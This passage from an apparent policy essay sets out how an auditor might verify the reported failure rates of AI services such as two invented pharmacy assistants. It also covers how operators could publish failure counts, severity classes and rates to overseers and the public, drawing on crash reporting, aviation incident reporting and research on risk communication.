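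*Exposure.* Pharmacies pay per question, so an auditor can check the operator's reported total of 730 million questions against the pharmacies' invoices. If the invoices add up to only 600 million, the other 130 million may be the operator's own test queries. Without those, the 73,000 failures would give a rate of 1.2 per 10,000 real questions. For a car fleet, the auditor could compare logged miles with odometer readings.

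Data on failures also needs an independent source. NHTSA compares company reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to see whether any crashes are missing.

*Grading.* The auditor should choose the sample, because an operator who chooses it can leave out awkward cases. The graders shouldn't see the original grades. A random sample of all answers would probably contain no failures, so regrading the 1,000 flagged answers in which the operator's pharmacists found 83 failures is more useful. If the auditor's pharmacists find 125 failures in the same answers, the estimated rate rises to 1.5 per 10,000. The auditor's pharmacists should then check their reasons against the written definition, since the operator's pharmacists may have been right.

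The operator has already planted failures to estimate how many its detector misses, but it may have chosen ones that are easy to detect. The auditor should write new ones and insert them where the monitoring system will process them but no patient will see them. If the system flags only 60 of 100 instead of 90, the estimated failure rate rises from 1.0 to 1.5 per 10,000. The stricter grading raises it further, to about 2.3, which is well outside the published interval.

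With daily counts, the auditor can test whether failures cluster. If they do, an interval that assumed independence is too narrow. A design effect of 4 would double its width, from 0.8–1.2 to 0.6–1.4. This test needs no patient data, so an operator could publish the counts for anyone to check.

The operator may say that its largest event was 300 wrong answers from one fault. The auditor can check this by comparing the daily failure counts with release dates, outages and customer complaints. A jump in failures the day after an update suggests a common cause, even if the operator listed those failures as unrelated.

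*Version.* Pan and colleagues want every incident rate to be published with the exact version and measurement method it refers to. An operator can identify a version with a *hash*, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. An auditor compares the hashes in the test records with those of the model, instructions and tools now in service. An auditor with little time should make this comparison first, because the other checks are of little use if the evidence concerns a retired version.

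People without special access can test a public service by asking it questions and grading the answers, as Oumi did with Google's AI Overviews. This method can measure a failure rate of several percent, but measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 would be very expensive. It can't show how many people use the service or whether its monitoring works.

### Companies' objections

#### Privacy

Conversations with a pharmacy assistant contain health details, and patients haven't agreed to let an auditor read them. However, four of the six checks need only totals, dates and technical records, and the check that plants failures can use invented patients. Regrading requires real answers, but an auditor can do it on the operator's premises after the operator has removed names and other identifying details. Pan and colleagues accept that an operator may protect sensitive content, provided enough of the record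 remains to reconstruct what happened.

To protect privacy, NASA's staff remove names from voluntary aviation reports and destroy the originals, so nobody can later check a report against its source. An AI operator that deletes conversations immediately has the same problem. Keeping conversations for a fixed period, long enough for an audit, would be a reasonable compromise.

#### Trade secrets

Competitors can tell from usage figures how fast a business is growing, and details of a failure can reveal how a system works. NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for three items: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. It treats the rest of the form as public, apart from personal information. The written account is often the most useful part, and IIHS asked NHTSA to stop companies from redacting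 all of it. IIHS also questioned why some companies hide road names, which other crash databases include.

Confidentiality is a better argument against publication than against an audit. A regulator can see mileage or question counts without publishing them, and an auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement. The objection to publishing mileage is also weaker now that Waymo publishes its own for each city.

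#### Penalties for candour

An operator that searches hard for failures will find more of them than an operator that doesn't, and may look worse as a result. NHTSA warns of this effect in its driver-assistance data. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on owners to report them. Publishing the detection rate, the share of failures that the operator finds, next to the failure count helps correct this. An operator that finds 900 of its 1,000 failures then looks better than one that finds 200 of 1,000.

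Fear of punishment is harder to deal with. In aviation, the FAA won't fine a person or suspend their licence for a violation if:

- the violation was not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it

The FAA may still record the violation. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA asked NASA to run the programme because it recognised people would not trust a system run by the agency that could punish them. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* adds that such reports can often explain why a person made a mistake or a system failed, which a count can't do.

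AI companies can fairly cite this record when asking for a protected reporting channel, but it doesn't support exempting them from mandatory reports. The protection excludes accidents, which operators must report, and it mainly benefits individual staff. Immunity for a company would be different, because the company also profits from the product. A closer equivalent would let an engineer report a near miss to an independent body without risking their job, while the company remained responsible for serious failures.

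#### Gaming of metrics

Once a failure rate affects sales or licences, operators have a reason to improve the number without improving the system. They can add easy demands, narrow the definition of failure or stop looking for rare failures. A driverless car could hand control to a person just before a crash so that the crash counts as a human driver's. NHTSA makes this much harder by covering crashes in which the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The duty to report also begins when a company learns of an alleged crash, so the company can't avoid it by declining to confirm what happened.

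NHTSA has refused to require independent verification, which it says would delay reports and add to the burden on companies. That is a good reason not to verify each crash before a company reports it, but an auditor can check a sample months later without delaying the reports. The existing reporting burden is modest. NHTSA estimates two hours per report and 19,208 hours a year, the work of about 11 full-time employees across some 110 companies. IIHS suggests reducing it further by dropping full reports of crashes too minor for people to report to the police, which would free time for recording mileage.

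## What to tell overseers and what to tell the public

An audit can confirm the figures in a claim, but the operator must still choose which figures to publish and for whom. An overseer here is anyone who can approve, restrict or stop a system, such as a regulator, a hospital board or an insurer. Overseers can study a page of figures and ask for more, while most users will read at most a few sentences before deciding whether to rely on an answer. Both need more than the AI laws require operators to report.

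### Which figure should come first

A headline has room for about one figure, so an operator should assume that many people will see only the first one. The table shows how each measure could mislead someone who saw only that measure for systems A and B, the two pharmacy assistants.

| First figure | Decision it serves | How it misleads alone |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Choosing between systems for the same job | B looks twice as good as A, despite having five times as many serious failures |
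| Failure count | Planning staff and budgets, or judging the total burden | A small rival with 6,000 failures in 20 million questions looks safer than A, although its rate is three times as high |
| Tail severity | Deciding whether to allow the system and which safeguards to require | A system with a million mild failures and no severe ones ranks first |
| Largest common-cause event | Preparing for a bad day and controlling updates | If B's faulty update had reached only 1% of traffic, B's worst day would have been no worse than A's, but B would still have had 2.5 times as many serious failures |

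An overseer should first see the yearly number of serious failures beside the number that people would have made doing the same work. The overseer has to decide whether the system may operate at its present scale, and can use these two numbers to compare the harm from allowing it with the harm from refusing. The size of the largest event should come second, because a yearly total doesn't show it. The count of serious failures depends on severity grades, which trained physicians often disagree about. An overseer who distrusts the grades can use the total number of failures instead, if the operator has published it.

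A patient needs to see the rate per question first, because it applies to the answer they are about to read. The rate of serious failures should come immediately after, or B will look like the safer choice.

### The overseer's version

Both systems and all the figures in their statements are invented. The figures that first appear here are the dates, the version numbers, B's intervals and detection results, and the baseline of pharmacists answering by phone.

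| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | A dose outside the official label's range, a missed dangerous combination, or a citation that does not support the answer | Same |
| Unit | One question | Same |
| Version and dates | Version 4.2, from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2026 | Version 7.0, except for version 7.1 on 10 March; same dates |
| Exposure | 730 million questions | 730 million questions |
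| Failure rate (95% interval) | 1.0 per 10,000 (0.8 to 1.2) | 0.5 per 10,000 (0.4 to 0.6) |
| Failures in the year | 73,000 (58,400 to 87,600) | 36,500 (29,200 to 43,800) |
| Failures that could cause under 1 day of illness | 65,700 | 32,850 |
| 1 to 9 days | 7,227 | 3,285 |
| 10 to 99 days (serious) | 66 | 345 |
| 100 to 999 days (serious) | 7 | 18 |
| 1,000 days or more (serious) | 0 | 2 |
| Worst day and its cause | About 240 failures, with no common cause found | 18,250 failures on 10 March, about 18,200 of them from an update that misread a table of doses |
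| Baseline: pharmacists answering by phone | 2 failures per 10,000, or 146,000 in the year, 146 of them serious | Same |
| Detection | Pharmacists check a random sample of a detector's flags, plus every flag about a dangerous dose or combination. The detector caught 90 of 100 planted failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers | Same |
| What would void the claim | A change to the model, its instructions or the drug database; use for newborns; evidence that the detector misses more than 10% of real failures | Same, plus any update that reaches all users at once |

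B's interval describes last year and doesn't forecast next year. One faulty update in a year is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from one every 40 years to 5.6 a year. At 5.6 a year, each as large as last year's, B's rate would be 1.6 per 10,000, worse than A's.

A's count of zero in the most severe class is also weak evidence, because its upper bound of about 3 a year is higher than B's count of 2.

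The next table shows what an overseer could wrongly conclude if the operator removed one line.

| Line removed | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | A rival that ignores unsupported citations is more accurate than A |
| Unit | A's rate of 1 in 10,000 applies to a whole conversation, when for ten questions it is about 1 in 1,000 |
| Version and dates | The record describes the version that the operator released last week |
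| Interval | A rival with a measured rate of 1.1 per 10,000 is clearly worse than A |
| Severity classes | B does half as much harm as A |
| Worst day | B produces about 100 wrong answers every day |
| Baseline | A's 73 serious failures are a reason to close it, although pharmacists on the phone would have made 146 |
| Detection | A's 73,000 failures are a reliable total, when a detector that caught only 20% of real failures would mean about 330,000 |
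| What would void the claim | The figures apply to newborns |

A reader can calculate any one of exposure, rate and count from the other two. All three are still worth publishing, so that an auditor can check them against each other.

### How people understand risk figures

Most of the evidence on wording comes from medicine. Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, compared common advice with 1,119 findings from 316 papers. They found strong support for avoiding words such as "rare", figures in the form "1 in X", and relative risks, all of which can make a risk or benefit seem larger than it is. They also concluded that no single format is best for every purpose.

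#### Words

*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) sets out a fixed scale that European medicine leaflets have used for side effects. "Common" means at least 1 in 100 but less than 1 in 10. "Rare" means at least 1 in 10,000 but less than 1 in 1,000, and "very rare" means less than 1 in 10,000. On this scale, A's wrong answers are rare and B's are very rare. Serious failures are very rare for both systems, so the scale doesn't show that their rates differ fivefold.

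Readers also take the words to mean much larger numbers than intended. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" put its chance at 18.0% on average, compared with 2.1% for those who saw a number. For "common", the averages were 34.2% and 8.1%. In a trial with 339 people, putting the word next to the number still raised estimates for every side effect tested.

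Numbers do not guarantee understanding either. The 2.1% average is more than 20 times the top of the "rare" range. Across ten randomised trials, Büchter and colleagues found that words nearly always produced higher estimates than numbers. They also found that only 9% to 50% of people who received a number gave the correct probability.

People who overestimate a number don't always feel at risk. Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017) surveyed 1,003 adults in England for *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect*. According to Yang and colleagues, 45.0% of them thought a "common" side effect was likely to affect them, but only 5.8% thought so of a "rare" one.

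The result also depends on whether researchers give people the word or the number. *Risk communication in clinical trials* gave people a frequency and asked them to choose the word. For 1 in 4,000, which is "rare" on the European scale, 24% chose "rare" and 34% chose "uncommon". Many people given the number therefore reserve "rare" for something less frequent than 1 in 4,000. Yet statin patients given the word put the chance at almost one in five. An operator can't rely on a better definition of "rare" to fix this.

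#### Relative and absolute figures

Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, asked 2,978 volunteers to imagine a 6% risk of heart disease over ten years, which statins would cut by 30%, to about 4.2%. When shown the relative reduction, 74% chose the drug, compared with 51% to 56% for five ways of presenting the absolute benefit. The gap was similar whether or not people cared strongly about avoiding heart disease, so the relative figure did not simply help them act on their values. The volunteers were unusually well educated, with 63% reporting at least 17 years of education.

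Professional training doesn't remove the effect. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking*, 68% of family doctors accepted a drug that would halve the risk of death from heart disease. Only 18% accepted the same drug when the question described a rise from 98% to 99% in the chance of avoiding such a death. The second version replaced death with survival as well as a relative figure with absolute ones, so we can't attribute the whole gap to relative risk. Still, overseers are also professionals reading summaries, and they may be swayed in the same way.

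A relative figure can do harm when the absolute risk is small. In 1995, British women learned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was about 14 in 100,000, but many women stopped taking the pill, and Büchter and colleagues report that many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed.

Reliability claims can leave out needed context by giving a percentage reduction without absolute figures. OpenAI, for example, announced percentage falls in undesired responses without giving the failure rates in live use. Waymo does better by printing "55 fewer" next to its 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes.

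#### Frequencies, percentages and denominators

Evidence is mixed for the common advice to write "3 in 10,000" instead of "0.03%". *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) found that risks generally seemed equally large as percentages and as rates per 100 or 1,000. Its companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (2025), found conflicting results on which format people read or remember more accurately. By contrast, *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that percentages were clearest but made the risk seem lowest, and suggested also showing a frequency.

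Frequencies have a clearer advantage when readers need to compare risks. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates per 100 or 1,000 than from percentages or "1 in X". Readers can compare 5 and 10 in 100,000 more easily than 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000, where the larger number means the smaller risk. The "1 in X" format also tends to make a risk seem bigger. Ancker and colleagues counted 16 findings that showed this effect and 6 that didn't.

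*Denominator neglect* is the tendency to notice the number of bad outcomes and pay too little attention to the total number of cases. *How to make a risk seem riskier* describes an experiment by Yamagishi (1997) in which people rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 in 100, although the second risk is almost twice as high.

Later experiments have found a weaker effect. Jie (2022), in *Frequency or total number?*, asked 622 people to imagine a business trip to a country where 1 in 10,000 people had COVID-19, and varied only how the rate was written. Perceived risk was much the same from 1 in 10,000 up to 1,000 in 10 million, rose at 10,000 in 100 million, and then levelled off. An operator therefore has some freedom to choose a convenient denominator, but very large numerators may make a risk seem higher.

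A large exposed group can also make a risk seem smaller. Price and Matthews (2009), in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, found that people judged themselves less likely to suffer a harm as more people faced it, even when they knew the probability. A service that advertises its millions of users may make each of them feel safer than the failure rate warrants.

### The public version

Using one denominator throughout makes the two systems easier to compare, and a denominator of 10 million keeps every rate a whole number. The statements below avoid words like "rare" and give the period and the total as well as the rate. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* recommends naming the group and time period a figure covers, because readers can otherwise interpret "a 10% chance" differently.

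System A's public statement could read:

> From December 2025 to November 2026, Assistant A answered 730 million questions about medicines. About 1,000 in every 10 million answers were wrong, because they gave a dose outside the official range, missed a dangerous combination or cited a source that didn't support them. That is about 73,000 wrong answers, of which 73 (1 in every 10 million answers) could have put someone in hospital. Pharmacists answering the same questions by phone would have made about 146,000 errors, including 146 that serious. The worst day had about 240 wrong answers, with no single cause. These estimates allow for the tenth of errors our checks miss, and the yearly total of wrong answers is probably between 58,000 and 88,000. The estimates apply only to version 4.2, and don't cover answers about newborn babies.

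System B's could read:

> From December 2025 to November 2026, Assistant B answered 730 million questions about medicines. About 500 in every 10 million answers were wrong, because they gave a dose outside the official range, missed a dangerous combination or cited a source that didn't support them. That makes about 36,500 wrong answers, and 365 of them (5 in every 10 million answers) could have put someone in hospital. Pharmacists answering the same questions by phone would have made about 146,000 errors, but only 146 that serious. Half of our wrong answers came on 10 March, when a faulty update misread a table of doses and about 91,000 in every 10 million answers were wrong. These estimates allow for the tenth of errors our checks miss, and the yearly total is probably between 29,000 and 44,000. The figures apply only to version 7.0, not to newborn babies or later updates.

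The short versions leave out the finer severity classes and the detector's false-alarm rate, but removing anything else could mislead someone. Without the hospital figures, a patient comparing the statements would choose B. Without the comparison with pharmacists, a reader of A's statement might decide to phone a pharmacist instead, which on these figures would double the risk of both ordinary and serious errors. If B's operator removed the sentence about 10 March, a patient who got a dose that day would have no reason to check it again. If the operator removed the last sentence, users would apply last year's record to a version updated this morning.

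The "1 in every 10 million" in A's statement is a "1 in X" figure, so it may seem a little larger than it is. Writing "10 in every 100 million" would avoid this, but it would also change the 1,000 beside it to 10,000, the size at which perceived risk rose in Jie's experiment. An operator unsure which wording is clearer can test both on a few dozen users by asking which assistant makes more serious errors.

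### Whether large counts inform or alarm

Totals make a risk feel larger. In another of Jie's experiments, 398 people rated the risk of the same trip from 0 to 100. The average was 49 for those who read that 100,000 people in the country were infected and 27 for those who read that the infection rate was 0.0001. For those who read both figures, it was 30 to 32. In a separate experiment with 391 people, adding "1 in 10,000" to the total made no difference.

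No rating on that scale is correct, so it isn't obvious which of these groups was alarmed and which was informed. A better test is whether people can work out one figure from the other. Of those who saw only the decimal rate, 72% chose the wrong total for the country, and most of those guessed too low. They had to answer quickly, but many people also read press releases quickly. An operator that publishes only a rate can therefore expect many people to underestimate the number of failures. Jie suggests choosing the format according to whether the aim is to raise or lower perceived risk, but warns that this can distort understanding. An operator has an obvious interest in lowering perceived risk, which is a reason for an overseer to set the format.

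The closest evidence on openness about harm comes from research on vaccines. Scherer, Shaffer and colleagues (2016), in *Can the vaccine adverse event reporting system be used to increase vaccine*, gave 1,259 adults the standard leaflet on the HPV vaccine. One group also saw a summary of 24 disabilities and 7 deaths that people had reported as of about 10 million vaccinations, and that might be connected to the vaccine. Another group saw the summary and read the individual reports.

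| What people read | Would vaccinate a 12-year-old |
|---|---|
| Leaflet | 73% |
| Leaflet and summary counts | 78% |
| Leaflet, summary counts and individual reports | 61% |

The summary slightly increased trust in the health agency, while the individual reports reduced it. People who read the reports generally didn't blame the vaccine for the deaths. About 40% thought it had caused none of them, and only 2% thought it had caused all seven, according to The Communication Initiative.

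This supports publishing counts together with the exposure, but it isn't conclusive for AI. The vaccine counts were small, and readers might react differently to 73,000 wrong answers. The reported deaths also had no confirmed link to the vaccine, whereas an operator that describes a wrong dose usually knows that the error came from its system. Such a description can tell patients what to check, so it would be wrong to withhold it to protect the product's image. It should appear with the count and the exposure so that readers don't have to judge how common the error is from the description alone.

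Most of these experiments measured feelings or intentions shortly after reading. Ancker and colleagues found much stronger evidence that formats change how large a risk seems than that they change what people do. Better wording also can't correct an unsound count. The headline about Google's AI Overviews, for example, depended on an assumption about how many searches show one.

### Whether one summary score is ever justified

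Averages can hide the failure that matters most. Yang and colleagues describe a test in which 710 people read a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. About 96% recognised an overdose, 98% knew to give the first dose and 90% knew to call the emergency services immediately. Those figures average 95%, but only 81% understood the whole sequence of checking, giving the drug and calling.

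A single score is reasonable when one organisation makes the decision, bears the costs and knows how much each kind of failure costs. Suppose a pharmacy chain handles 50,000 questions a day and spends $10 correcting an ordinary failure and $5,000 correcting a serious one. System A's failures would cost about $27,000 a year and System B's about $55,000, so the chain should choose A. B would be cheaper only if a serious failure cost less than 126 times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even ratio calculated earlier. The score is useful for the chain's own accounting but unsuitable for a public label, because it leaves out the harm to a patient who ends up in hospital.

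A pass mark is easier to defend for the public if a system must pass on every measure separately. An overseer might allow at most 2 failures per 10,000 answers, at most 2 serious failures per 10 million, and no single event with more than 1,000 failures. A meets all three limits, while B easily meets the first but fails the other two. The overseer should apply the limits to the upper confidence bounds, so that an operator can't pass by testing too little. The pass mark should link to the full table, since a pass doesn't show how close a system came to failing.
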